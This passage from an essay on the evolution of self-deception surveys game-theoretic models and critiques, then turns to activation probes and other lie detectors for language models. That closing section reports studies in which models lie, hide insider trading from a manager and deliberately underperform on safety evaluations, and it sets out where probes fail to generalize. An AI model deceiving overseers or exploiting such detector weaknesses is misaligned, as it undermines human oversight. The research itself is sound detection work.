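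The self-deceiving types did better than the type that did not deceive itself, as Trivers would predict. Byrne and Kurland also examined how far this result depended on the players' powers of assessment and on how strongly one player's signals influenced the other's beliefs. That influence matters because conviction gives no advantage if the opponent ignores it. The subject of their game also favours self-deception, because a display before a fight is partly about willingness to fight, which an opponent can hardly check except by fighting, whereas a false claim about a roof is much easier to check.

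Ramírez and Marshall (2015), in *Self-deception can evolve under appropriate costs*, describe their model as the first designed to investigate Trivers' proposal, although Byrne and Kurland had published one 14 years earlier. Ramírez and Marshall's model adds an explicit penalty for knowing that one is deceiving. In it, a challenger confronts an animal that owns a resource. Each has a true fighting strength and judges the other's with some random error. If both choose to fight, the fight harms both and the stronger one gets the resource.

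Every animal also has an internal bias, k, which is how much it overestimates its own strength, and an external bias, s, which is how much it exaggerates that strength to its opponent. An animal with a large s and a k of zero is a conscious bluffer, though Ramírez and Marshall use "conscious" loosely, since their examples include frogs that inflate themselves. If k and s are equal, the animal believes its own display.

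The animals face two penalties. One is proportional to the difference between k and s and represents the effort of conscious deception. The other is proportional to the square of s and applies to a false display whether or not the animal believes it. Suppose both constants of proportionality are 1 and an animal exaggerates its strength by one unit. If it knows its true strength, the penalties are 1 for the conscious deception and 1 for the display, or 2 in total. The total falls to 1.5 if it believes half of the exaggeration and to 1 if it believes all of it. However, an animal that believes its exaggeration also relies on that inflated view of itself when deciding whether to fight.

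Ramírez and Marshall simulated populations in which animals with higher payoffs left more offspring and the biases mutated slightly. When conscious deception carried a penalty, the two biases generally moved closer together as the resource became more valuable relative to the cost of a fight and as animals judged each other less accurately. When the resource was valuable enough and the judgments were inaccurate enough, the biases became roughly equal. Conscious bluffing could persist when animals judged each other accurately and the resource was worth much more than a fight cost.

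A small difference between k and s doesn't by itself show self-deception, because an unbiased animal that displays honestly also has a difference of zero. Ramírez and Marshall therefore compared the internal biases that evolved with and without the penalty. When resources were valuable and judgments inaccurate, the biases were larger with the penalty, which supports the step from Trivers' premise to his conclusion. Critics have doubted that self-deception could survive where exposure leads to injury. In these simulations it evolved under some conditions, even though fights expose false beliefs about strength, since the stronger animal wins whatever either animal believes.

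But Ramírez and Marshall assumed the premise in dispute by choosing the penalty on conscious deception themselves, setting its constant at 0, 0.5 or 1. No animal in their model tries to tell whether its opponent believes its own display. In the payoff model, the corresponding penalty is (h − f)(G + L), which depends on how well listeners read the speaker. The simulations can't show that ancestral people faced a penalty of any particular size.

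A simpler version of their model, without bluffing, raises a different difficulty. Challengers always fought, and owners fought back whenever they expected a positive payoff. If the resource was worth exactly twice the cost of a fight, unbiased owners did best. If it was worth more, owners did best when they *underestimated* their own strength, because noisy judgments would otherwise have made them fight too often. If it was worth between one and two times the cost, they did best when they overestimated their strength. When judgments contained no error, owners needed no bias.

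So a biased view of oneself can be useful even when nobody is deceiving anyone, and some of the bias in the larger model may have evolved because of that benefit. Ramírez and Marshall note that the benefit depends on the decision rule they gave the animals. Pinker would change the rule rather than the estimate, but the animals in the model could not change their rule.

*A sheep in wolf's clothing*, Zareyan's 2018 thesis, models "deep" deception, which covers several signals at once. For example, a harmless animal that copies a dangerous one's colours, movements and smell deceives more deeply than one that copies only its colours. In the model, deception became deeper when receivers examined more signals, when their mistakes harmed them more and when successful deception brought larger benefits. Deep deception was most common when mistakes were very harmful and receivers could detect cruder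 deception with little effort.

The second condition is a problem for Trivers, because people in experiments struggle to detect even crude lies. Deep deception also differs from self-deception, since a good actor can control several signals while knowing the truth. Zareyan suggests that one part of a mind might pass false information to another to prevent leaks, but does not model this. The journal version, *A sheep in wolf's clothing* (2019), points out that the deceived could also respond by ignoring the signals. If buyers stopped listening to owners' assurances, neither liars nor self-deceivers would have anything to gain.

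### When detection can favour honesty

Honesty never earns anything in the payoff model, so without a surveyor, a better sincerity check makes an owner honest only if a false belief would harm her badly. With G and L at 5, the harm, c, has to be above 4.95. Below that, the strong detector makes self-deception her best choice. The result can change if people choose their partners and trustworthy people get better deals.

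In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) observes that a blush may embarrass a liar, but being known as a blusher is a great advantage where people need to trust one another. In his model, preferences develop according to how well they help people keep commitments they will later be tempted to break. A person with a conscience may do better than a purely selfish one if others can recognize it.

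In Frank's argument, a population ends up with both cooperators and defectors when recognizing them takes effort. In an illustrative case, two cooperators who work together get 4 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector who exploits a cooperator gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. Anyone can give up 1 unit of payoff to scrutinize potential partners and learn for certain which type they are.

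A cooperator who scrutinizes potential partners, at a cost of 1, finds another cooperator and gets 4 − 1 = 3. One who trusts the first person to come along gets, on average, 4 times the share of cooperators in the population. Scrutiny is therefore worthwhile only while that share is below 75%. Below 75%, cooperators scrutinize and get 3, while defectors can find only each other and get 2, so the share of cooperators rises. Above 75%, cooperators stop scrutinizing and defectors do better by exploiting them. The population settles at 75% cooperators. If scrutiny costs 1.5, it settles at 62.5%, consistent with the Living Economics website's rule that costlier character detection means a higher proportion of defectors.

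Trivers' defenders can cite this mixture as another reason why everyday detection might be poor. If most people are trustworthy, close scrutiny is often not worth the trouble, even for listeners who could do it well. But judges in experiments have been told to look for lies and still do little better than chance, so the effort of scrutiny can't be the whole explanation.

In the house sale, Frank's idea amounts to a reward for candour. Suppose an owner gains T if she admits the leak and the buyer believes her, because he then recommends her to his friends. Her expected gain from honesty is (1 − f)T − fL. With G at 5, c at 1 and no surveyor, honesty beats self-deception under the strong detector if T is more than about 4. That detector clears nearly everyone who is honest, so honest owners are more likely to get this reward, but self-deceivers are also more likely to get their gain.

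In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier compared people who keep an agreement if they expect the other side to keep it ("constrained maximizers") with people who break agreements whenever it pays ("straightforward maximizers"). If no one could read anyone else's disposition, straightforward maximizers would do better. Gauthier supposed that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

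Suppose each person has a utility of 1/3 without a deal and 2/3 when both sides keep one. Exploiting a partner brings 1, and the victim gets 0. Let r be the share of constrained people in the population, let p be the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and let e be the chance that a straightforward person fools a constrained one. Compared with making no deal, the average gains are:

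constrained = [rp − (1 − r)e]/3

straightforward = 2re/3

Constrained people do better when p/e is greater than (1 + r)/r, where p is the probability of mutual recognition, e is the probability of exploitation, and r is the constrained share of the population. Mutual recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and more than twice as likely even if nearly everyone is.

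The lie-detection rates give a rough idea of how strong detection must be, assuming people read dispositions as well as they read statements. If two constrained people judge each other independently at the strangers' rates, they will both trust each other 0.61 × 0.61 = 37% of the time, while a straightforward person will fool a constrained one 53% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 0.7, so being constrained is never an advantage. With the strong detector, the ratio is almost 20, and being constrained is an advantage when constrained people are more than about 5% of the population.

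*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) refines Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation and examining what values the measures of translucency can take. Franssen still finds the argument defective as an account of rational choice, because it seems to work only for a single rational actor entering a population of people who simply follow rules. This objection is weaker against an evolutionary version of the argument, since natural selection can act on inherited rules without anyone choosing them.

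Self-deception is a greater threat to both arguments. A man may sincerely promise to repay a favour next winter and then find excuses when winter comes. If his neighbours can detect only his present sincerity, he will pass for a trustworthy partner. Frank's and Gauthier's arguments require that they can detect something that predicts what he will do, such as a conscience that will still trouble him in winter. A record of past favours is better evidence of that than a steady voice, and consulting it is like checking facts.

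### Whether people deceive themselves more before better detectors

If self-deception protects people from lie detection, they might deceive themselves more when a listener is harder to fool. The psychologists Hui Jing Lu and Lei Chang made this prediction and tested it using social status. They argued that people of low status have more to gain by deceiving, while people of high status have more to lose and better access to accurate information. The arms race would then have been mainly between low-status deceivers and high-status detectors.

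Lu and Chang's approach relies on memory. A person who has hidden food might forget where it is while a more powerful person is looking for it, then remember once the danger has passed. Researchers can test for this by measuring recall while participants still have someone to deceive and again afterwards. If participants fail to recall information in the first test but recall it in the second, they may have hidden it from themselves. Lu and Chang reported this pattern in low-status participants with a motive to deceive when the target had high status, but not when the target was an equal. Their 2014 experiment again compared high-status with equal-status targets.

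Temporary forgetting would make self-deception much less harmful to the self-deceiver. If the owner forgot about the leak only while she was showing the house, she could still put a bucket under it that evening. If this reduced c by nine tenths, the stakes needed at the strangers' rates would fall from 12.5 times the original c to 1.25 times. Temporary forgetting would also meet Pinker's strict definition of self-deception, because her mind would have to keep an accurate record and control when she could recall it. But it would not help the owner who never looked in the loft, since she has no accurate memory to recover.

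Memory tests of this kind cannot distinguish a participant who has forgotten an item from one who remembers it and deliberately leaves it out. A convincing test needs either a reward for accurate recall that outweighs the motive to deceive or a measure of memory that participants cannot easily fake.

Status is also an imperfect measure of skill at detecting lies. High-status listeners raise the stakes, which favours self-deception in the payoff model. But their better access to information helps them check facts, which exposes a self-deceiver as easily as a liar. Lu and Chang's prediction holds only if the higher stakes and any greater skill at judging sincerity outweigh that effect. Jian and colleagues (2019) cite a 2018 experiment by Ren and colleagues in which people of high status had better self-control and deceived themselves less, so differences between status groups may come from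 self-control rather than the risk of detection.

Lu and Chang also suggested that people deceive themselves more before a larger audience, because each listener adds to the risk of detection. The payoff model supports this only in some cases. Suppose that a single accusation ruins a speaker and that listeners judge independently at the strangers' rates. With two listeners, the gap between liars' and sincere speakers' chances of being accused grows from 8 to 9 percentage points. With five it shrinks to 4, because at least one listener will wrongly accuse a sincere speaker 92% of the time. A large audience favours sincerity more clearly if its members compare impressions before accusing anyone, or if each can refuse a separate deal.

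On the effect of audiences, Lu and Chang reported that participants were less likely to think of moral issues when they saw fewer pictures of eyes. But people can think less about morality without holding a false belief about their own morals. A more direct experiment would keep the listener's status constant and separately vary how well he can judge sincerity and how easily he can check the facts. If Trivers is right, participants should deceive themselves more as the listener gets better at judging sincerity, but less as the facts become easier to check.

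## Benefits of self-deception that need no lie detector

If listeners doubted liars and honest speakers equally often, the owner would gain nothing by believing that her roof is sound, and in the payoff model she would do worse than a liar by the full harm of her false belief. Critics of Trivers still have to show that self-deception has no other benefit large enough to outweigh that harm. Von Hippel and Trivers name two benefits that might be large enough. Self-deceivers save the mental effort of lying, and they may suffer less if the falsehood comes out. Other researchers look for the benefit in the self-deceiver's mind. A useful test of each proposal is whether the benefit would remain if listeners could not read sincerity at all.

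### A lighter mental load

Lying takes up working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. A homeowner who has to invent a history for her roof while selling her house has less attention left for negotiating the price. If she had deceived herself about the roof, she would only have to report what she believed. This benefit doesn't depend on the buyer's ability to judge sincerity, because someone who lies by letter also has to invent a story and keep it consistent.

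The evidence that lying takes effort is fairly good. In timed experiments, people answer even simple questions more slowly when they lie. The pauses and reduced blinking of Vrij's lying suspects also suggest effort.

The evidence that self-deception reduces the mental effort of lying is weaker. Experiments that varied the mental load on people who were deceiving someone found more self-deception under heavier load, as expected if losing track of the truth makes deceiving easier. But the researchers inferred self-deception from memory failures, and a heavy load makes people forget things whether or not forgetting helps them. A more direct test would give liars, self-deceivers and honest speakers a second task during the conversation and compare how well they did it.

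Even if the relief is real, it may be small. The effort of lying lasts only as long as the conversation, whereas a false belief can do harm for as long as the owner holds it. Suppose that lying takes 0.1 units of effort per viewing and the false belief does 1 unit of harm in total. The owner would have to lie at more than ten viewings before self-deception became the better choice, and by then lying would probably take less effort because she would know her story by heart. Self-deception takes some effort too, since she has to keep finding reasons not to climb into the loft. The liar also gains something from her effort because, as Mercier pointed out, a speaker who knows the truth can adjust her story to the listener.

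Self-deception saves more effort when a person has to keep up a pretence all day. A man who pretends he still loves his wife has to act at every meal, and practice helps him less because each conversation is new. Persuading himself that he still loves her would spare him this work. Part of the work depends on detection, since he could stop watching her face for suspicion if he had no fear of being found out, but he would still have to think of affectionate things to say.

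### Milder punishment after discovery

People usually forgive a mistake more readily than a lie. If a house's roof leaks a month after the sale, the buyer may be angrier with an owner who knew about the problem than with one who didn't. Self-deception could therefore reduce the deceiver's losses when a fact check exposes the falsehood, where sincerity otherwise gives no protection.

However, a liar can also say that she had no idea. If the buyer can't tell her plea from a sincere one, he will treat both with equal leniency, and the self-deceiver has no advantage over the liar. Von Hippel and Trivers concede that a conscious liar can plead ignorance, but they rely on cues to deception to expose the plea, which again assumes the disputed premise that people can detect lies well.

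Suppose a discovered deceiver loses 5 units if the buyer thinks she knew about the leak and 2 if he accepts that she didn't. If he judges pleas of ignorance as well as strangers judge recorded statements, he will reject 47% of liars' pleas and 39% of sincere ones. A liar then loses 3.41 units on average and a self-deceiver 3.17. Both lose much less than they would without the chance of leniency, but the self-deceiver saves only 0.24 units more than the liar. If the buyer were as accurate as the police officers who judged real suspects in 2006, the difference would be 1.29 units.

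The buyer may well judge the owner's plea of ignorance more accurately than he judged her original assurance, because by then he is suspicious, can ask questions, and has a reason to look for evidence of what she knew. A roofer's estimate from last spring would show that she was lying, but an owner who never let anyone inspect the loft has no such estimate. Her ignorance can therefore protect her even if people are very bad at reading behaviour. But this part of the benefit comes from avoiding the information, and an owner who suspects a leak can avoid inspections consciously. The buyer may also think that she ought to have looked, in which case he will show little leniency even if she is sincere.

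### Benefits to the self-deceiver alone

In another reply to the 2011 article, the psychologist Louisa Egan argued that self-deception benefits the individual directly, so it may have evolved for those benefits rather than as a means of deceiving others. If she is right, self-deception is still an adaptation, but Trivers was wrong about its function.

McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec set out a detailed proposal of this kind in *Protesting too much*. A person without a conscience can lie calmly and keep accurate beliefs, so they ask why psychopathy is not universal if lying smoothly is so valuable. They answer that most people want to see themselves as moral, and that self-deception spares them the awareness of their own treachery. They illustrate this with a borrowed joke about the British prime minister Gladstone, who, like every politician, always had a card up his sleeve, but thought the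 Lord had put it there.

*Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) describes the same discomfort in people who behave badly while needing to think well of themselves, and notes that several scholars think self-deception aids unethical behaviour. An owner who would feel too guilty to lie about the roof can mislead the buyer if she doesn't know she is doing it. The private benefit would then also help her deceive others, which is Trivers's subject, by removing her reluctance, even if no listener could have caught her.

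The proposal also needs to explain how people could be convinced by their own assurances. McKay and colleagues suppose that one part of the mind sends messages and another interprets them, and that the two cannot share information internally, so the interpreting part learns only from what the person says and does. When the owner tells her sister that she has always kept a sound house, this part also receives the message and may treat it as evidence about what sort of person she is. McKay and colleagues call this *self-signalling*. If the interpreting part takes the message at face value, the owner comes to believe it and, as a side benefit, may be able to deceive the buyer without guilt.

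A less trusting receiver will discount the message, because the sender has an obvious motive to flatter. The receiver would give little weight to "I keep a sound house", which could be a boast, but full weight to "I have been neglecting the house", which has no flattering motive behind it. Yet the owner may keep repeating the boast, because once she has begun to claim that the house is sound, stopping could hurt her self-esteem more than repeating it helps. McKay and colleagues use this to explain why some people repeatedly affirm things about themselves without seeming to believe them. Under the motivated-bias definition, such people are not self-deceivers, because they have failed to acquire the false belief.

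The same account allows self-deception to occur without the deception of others, and vice versa. Some people have severe self-doubt but appear confident, while others convince themselves of their worth but fail to convince anyone else. McKay and colleagues accept that occasional cases like these would not refute von Hippel and Trivers, whose theory predicts only that people who can't deceive themselves will generally be poor at deceiving others.

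Self-deception can relieve guilt even if nobody can detect lies, but only in people who have a conscience, and selection could have removed the guilt by weakening the conscience instead. One possible reason it didn't, based on Frank's work on commitment, is that people prefer partners whose conscience they can recognize. If so, the benefit still depends on people judging one another, though they judge character rather than particular lies. A conscience might also be useful because it keeps people from doing things that their neighbours would discover from the facts, without any skill at judging sincerity.

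### Pinker's objection to private benefits

Pinker rejects explanations in which self-deception evolved for a purely internal benefit, because selection acts only on what an animal does. A belief leads to behaviour through a decision rule, and if two minds would behave identically in the situation at hand, selection there favours neither. If some other decision uses the same information, selection will favour the mind with the accurate belief, as his example of the misread thermometer and the frozen plants was meant to show. If no other decision uses it, the mind doesn't need a separate belief and could manage with a reflex. Pinker also anticipates the reply that brains are imperfect. He argues that without good design as a standard of comparison, people can pass off any quirk of the mind as an adaptation.

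Trivers had said something similar eleven years earlier in *Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*. He wrote that the prospects for explaining self-deception in a solitary organism "seem difficult, if not hopeless", but he also proposed that self-deception helps by keeping people hopeful about the future. He drew on the psychologist Shelley Taylor, who had found that people with inflated views of themselves tend to be in better spirits, while depressed people judge their situations more accurately.

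Van Leeuwen, in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception*, accepts Taylor's correlations but thinks that good spirits probably cause flattering beliefs, rather than the reverse. Many accomplished people know that they are accomplished and are still unhappy. Telling a cheerful woman that she drives no better than average would disappoint her for a while but hardly change her outlook. These examples show that hope and illusion can exist separately, so selection could have produced hope alone. They don't settle whether good spirits cause flattering beliefs or the reverse.

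Others think that some false beliefs can meet Pinker's challenge. In *The evolution of misbelief* (2009), Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that were systematically useful. They excluded any case in which a sensible policy of action would have brought the same benefit without the belief, and any in which the false belief was a mere by-product. Of the candidates they surveyed, only positive illusions passed. *Self-deception's adaptive value* also defends the benefit of a flattering self-image against Van Leeuwen, with evidence from the winner effect, in which an animal that has won one contest becomes more likely to win the next. But an animal could fight harder after a victory without overrating its strength, so Pinker can ask why selection didn't just make it more willing to fight. Confidence is more plausibly useful when other people respond to it, and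 von Hippel and Trivers credit unwarranted confidence with many social advantages, though a good actor can display confidence without feeling it.

Pinker's argument has a gap when it comes to guilt. He assumes that many decisions depend on the same belief, but that the rule behind a decision is easy to change on its own. But a conscience is a rule that affects many decisions, including how its owner treats her sister and whether she repays her debts, so weakening it could do more damage than one false belief about a roof. Pinker could answer that selection might add an exception to the rule, so that people felt no guilt about misleading strangers. That would work as well as self-deception if such exceptions arose easily, but nobody knows whether they do. Relief from guilt is therefore still a possible benefit of self-deception, but there is no evidence that it was large enough to matter.

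### Self-deception as a by-product

Self-deception might also exist without having been useful to anyone. Van Leeuwen thinks it is a *spandrel*, a trait that comes with the rest of an organism's structure and that selection did not favour for its own sake. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin took the term from architecture, where spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that necessarily form between rounded arches when a builder sets a dome on them.

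Van Leeuwen names five features of the mind that together could make people deceive themselves. They would work roughly as follows in the house owner. She dislikes discomfort, and thinking about the ceiling is uncomfortable. She can choose what to attend to, so she thinks about the dry winter instead of the stain. Her settled beliefs resist change, as everyone's must, or one odd fact could overturn them all. She prefers a simple picture of the world, and admitting the leak would mean revising what she thinks of her builder, her savings and her own good sense. She also knows that believing in success sometimes helps bring it about, and she wrongly applies this to the roof, as people do when they try to win a lottery by believing they will.

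All five features are useful, and Van Leeuwen supports most of them with evidence unrelated to self-deception. In a 1953 experiment by E. C. Cherry, for example, people heard a different voice in each ear and repeated the words from one of them. Afterwards they knew nothing of what the other voice had said. A mind that could not ignore things in this way would be overwhelmed. On this view, selection could hardly have removed self-deception without damaging abilities that people need.

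Van Leeuwen also argues against Trivers's account. He imagines an early human who finds food by the river and is asked where it is. If the man lies, he keeps all of it. If he tells the truth, he gets half. If he convinces himself that there is no food and goes on believing it, he gets none. To help him, the self-deception would have to begin with the conversation and end soon after it, and Van Leeuwen doubts that real self-deception works that way. Lu and Chang's experiments on temporary forgetting would be the best evidence that it sometimes does. The example works less well for beliefs that nobody acts on directly, such as a man's belief that he is a loyal friend.

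People also deceive themselves when they have nobody else to deceive. In Van Leeuwen's example, a quarterback persuades himself that his coach won't be angry if he plays badly, because the thought calms his nerves. He would be happy for everyone else to think the coach is a tyrant, since they might pity him. Self-deceivers also often convince only themselves. In a study at the University of Waterloo, Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross asked students to predict how their romantic relationships would turn out, and their predictions were less accurate than those of their roommates and parents. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because students have more reason to convince their partners than their roommates, and the comparison didn't include the partners' opinions of the students' sincerity.

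Van Leeuwen also objects that self-deceivers would have had to compete with people who lied well and kept their accurate beliefs. If ancestral populations contained such liars, the liars would have done better than the self-deceivers. If the populations were too uniform to contain them, they probably didn't contain a finely targeted capacity for self-deception either. This objection is another version of the critics' case, because people who know the truth can lie well only if listeners are poor at detecting lies. The by-product account doesn't depend on weak lie detection, because the five features would make people deceive themselves however good their listeners were at detecting lies.

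This matters for the fourth premise because self-deception could have become common without having a benefit. If it is a by-product of selective attention and stable beliefs, its prevalence shows only that it was not harmful enough for selection to remove those traits. Van Leeuwen offers this as a conjecture. He leaves open a weaker kind of adaptation, in which self-deception began as a by-product and then proved useful enough that selection did not remove it.

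Experiments cannot easily distinguish these views. In persuasion experiments, people assigned to argue for one side looked for favourable evidence, came to believe their side and wrote more convincingly. These results fit Trivers's theory, but they would also follow if wanting to win an argument steered people's attention in the same way as wanting their roof to be sound.

### Deceiving by not caring what is true

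Dunning proposes that people may deceive best when they don't care whether what they say is true. This is a stronger rival to adaptive self-deception than it first appears. An owner who doesn't care whether what she says about her roof is true avoids a false belief and still gets most of the benefits of self-deception. Her mental load is light, and if the roof leaks, she can truthfully say that she didn't know.

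Von Hippel and Trivers reply that important lies are about things that matter, and people can't help caring about those things. A homeowner cares about the state of his roof because he sleeps under it, and a man accused of theft can't be indifferent to whether he took the money. The reply seems right where the truth affects the speaker, but many important lies matter only to the listener. A dealer who praises the gearbox of a used car may never drive the car again, and he doesn't have to form a view about the gearbox.

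Dunning's alternative to self-deception, indifference, is strongest in the cases where self-deception would otherwise do best. A false belief does little harm when a person has no decisions to base on it, but that person also has little reason to care about the truth and can manage with indifference. Beliefs about oneself are the exception, because people seldom need to know exactly how loyal or generous they are, but hardly anyone is indifferent to the question.

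### How much survives if detection is weak

Without lie detection, natural selection could still have favoured self-deception because it helps people deceive others, but only by making deception less effortful or less troubling to the conscience. Milder punishment is a further benefit where buyers look for evidence of what a speaker knew. The other private benefits, if they exist, explain self-deception without any role for deceiving others. Nobody has measured any of these benefits against the harm of a false belief, and practice, indifference or a slightly weaker conscience could often have produced them with less harm. The fourth premise is thus unproven, but if it is false, the theory that could survive is much narrower than the one Trivers proposed. The narrower theory is most plausible for flattering beliefs about one's own character and feelings, which people present to the same companions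 for years.

If people deceive themselves to save effort or avoid guilt, rather than to avoid being caught lying, they should do it no more before a shrewd listener than before a gullible one. How much they do it should depend on how long they have to keep up the pretence and how much it would trouble them to know they were pretending.

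## Lie detectors for AI systems and how well they work

People who oversee an AI system have more evidence than a house buyer, who can judge an owner only by what she says and how she behaves. A language model turns text into numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces each word. Anyone who runs the model can record these numbers. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, has 62 layers, with 5,376 numbers at each layer for every word or part of a word (Kumar, 2026, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*).

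An overseer can also repeat a question hundreds of times. Repetition gives a human liar practice, but a model begins each conversation with no memory of the last unless somebody supplies it. The overseer can also run copies of the model side by side and change one detail. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, put multiple-choice questions to Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, first neutrally and then with signs that the user meant to do harm. They kept the questions that the model got right in the neutral version and wrong in the other, where it evidently had the right answer available and didn't give it.

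Calling such an answer a lie assumes that a model can have beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a practical test, in which a model believes a claim to the extent that treating it as believing that claim predicts what it does.

### How an activation probe works

An activation probe looks for a pattern in the activations that accompanies deception. The best-known recipe comes from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, followed it in these steps:

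1. They took about 200 simple factual statements, for example about the size of the blue whale.
2. They fed each statement to the model twice, as if the model had written it. One copy followed an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and the other followed an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person.
3. They recorded the activations at one layer. They left out the last five words or word parts, so that the probe could not learn whether the finished statement was true.
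4. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each activation a weight. It chooses weights that make the weighted sum high after the deceptive instruction and low after the honest one.
5. To judge a new response, they averaged its activations and applied the same weights.

The probe's score for a response is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w·h is their weighted sum and b is a constant. If w·h + b is 0, the score is 0.5, and if it is 2, the score is 0.88.

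Both versions of a training example contain the same statement, so the probe can learn only from the effect of the instruction. It learns to recognise a model told to be deceptive. Its makers hope that a model that deceives for other reasons will have similar internal activations.

A lie detector for an AI system gives each answer a score and flags the answer as deceptive if the score passes a threshold. As with a human judge's cutoff, lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate (or true positive rate) and the false-alarm rate (or false positive rate). Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, measured this trade-off in a detector for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They trained the detector on about 3,250 of the 65,000 examples in DolusChat, a dataset they had built. In one example, a company's log shows that its app recommended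 unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. One answer admits the incident and the other denies it. With a threshold strict enough to avoid nearly all false alarms, the detector caught about 35% of the deceptive answers. With a threshold loose enough to flag 25% of the truthful answers, it caught 99.8% of the deceptive ones.

Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Strangers who judge recordings of people reach about 0.56.

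### Results on staged lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on situations far removed from facts about whales. In one, a model playing a stock trader could conceal from its manager that it had traded on an inside tip. In another, a model deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's AUROC on such tests was above 0.96. Cundy and Gleave report that it caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The human figures are much lower:

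| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers watching recordings | 47% | 39% | 0.2 |
| Police officers judging real suspects (2006) | 73% | 30% | 1.1 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 95–99% | 1% | 4.0–4.7 |

The low end of the probe's range matches the hypothetical strong detector in the payoff model. In that model, a detector this strong made lying a losing strategy and self-deception a winning one. On these tests, the critics' first premise, that detectors do little better than chance, is false for machines.

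Even this detector would raise mostly false alarms if lies were rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive and the model gives 100,000 responses. With a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe catches 95 of the 100 deceptive responses and also flags 999 honest ones, so fewer than 9% of its alarms are correct. If one response in ten were deceptive, about 91% of its alarms would be correct. An overseer of a mostly honest model therefore needs a second test for flagged responses.

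The false alarm rate may also be higher than 1% for honest answers in difficult situations. Natarajan and colleagues note that the original probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and that later work found that such probes flagged fiction and harmless role-play.

### Lies unlike the training examples

*Liars' Bench* (2025), a benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, contains several kinds of lie that differ in what the model lies about and why. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used four of its test sets to examine probes for Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They had trained these probes partly on DolusChat. The results for their standard probe, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers, were:

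| What the model lied about | AUROC | Hit rate | AUROC of a probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, such as being human | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Whether it knew the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Whether it knew how to do a hazardous task | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

The probe detected lies about identity well, but on lies about the user's gender it was no better than a person judging whether a stranger is lying. On lies about hazardous knowledge, it scored the honest answer higher than the lie 87% of the time. Reversing its verdicts would correct most of these errors but make it fail on lies about identity, so an overseer would have to know in advance which kind of lie to expect. The 76% hit rate in the third row is misleading because honest answers there usually scored even higher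 than lies, so the probe probably flagged at least as many of them.

The last column comes from probes that Moustafa and colleagues trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half, using activations recorded after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. Their success means that the model's activations did contain information about each kind of lie, but probes trained on one kind failed to generalize to another. The comparison covers only two depths in the network and has no significance tests, but *Liars' Bench* had already reported a reversed result on hazardous knowledge, with an AUROC of 0.12, using a different model and probe.

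In a preprint on four sizes of Gemma 3, Kumar also found that probes detected the kind of lie they were trained on almost perfectly and other kinds poorly. For the largest model, a probe trained on instructed lies about facts had an AUROC of 1.00 on new examples of the same kind, 0.46 on role-played deception and 0.15 on statements that contradicted the model's earlier answers.

Kumar's results also cast doubt on what the probe was detecting. In 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had told the truth despite being instructed to lie. The probe separated these true answers from the honest examples about as well as it separated real lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 in the largest model. It may have detected an intention to deceive that the model did not act on, or merely the presence of the instruction.

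Natarajan and colleagues give an example of the same error. They told a model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. If a probe reacts to the temptation to lie rather than to lying, its hit rate and false-alarm rate move closer together in the situations where an overseer most needs to tell lies from truthful answers.

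Across ten datasets, the standard probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with a mean of 0.689. Natarajan and colleagues think that overseers should stop looking for a universal detector and build probes for the particular types of deception that worry them. They wrote training instructions for 16 types, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. When they picked the best probe for each dataset, the mean rose to 0.797, but this figure is inflated because they picked the probes after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they made new datasets for the 16 types, and the probe designed for each type beat the standard one in 12 cases.

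A universal probe depends on a model doing something similar internally each time it deceives. Smith and colleagues compare this with interrogation, which works on people only to the extent that lying makes them stressed. Some deceptions seem to share a pattern. Natarajan and colleagues' probes for evasion, exaggeration, trickery and white lies gave scores that rose and fell together, but their probe for counterfeiting behaved differently from all the others.

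Simpler methods can compete with probes. Wang and colleagues tested detectors on five sets of lies without giving them any labelled examples from those sets, because an overseer who could label a model's lies would have little need for a detector. Asking the model whether its own statements were true gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Their best method, which asked a version of the model given extra honesty training, reached 0.88. Truth probes did worse than these simple methods. The success of asking may be partly because three of the five sets used models that the researchers had trained to lie about particular things, and that training had not taught the models to defend their lies in other contexts. A model with a reason to protect its lies might be less likely to admit them.

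### Whether the test cases are really deception

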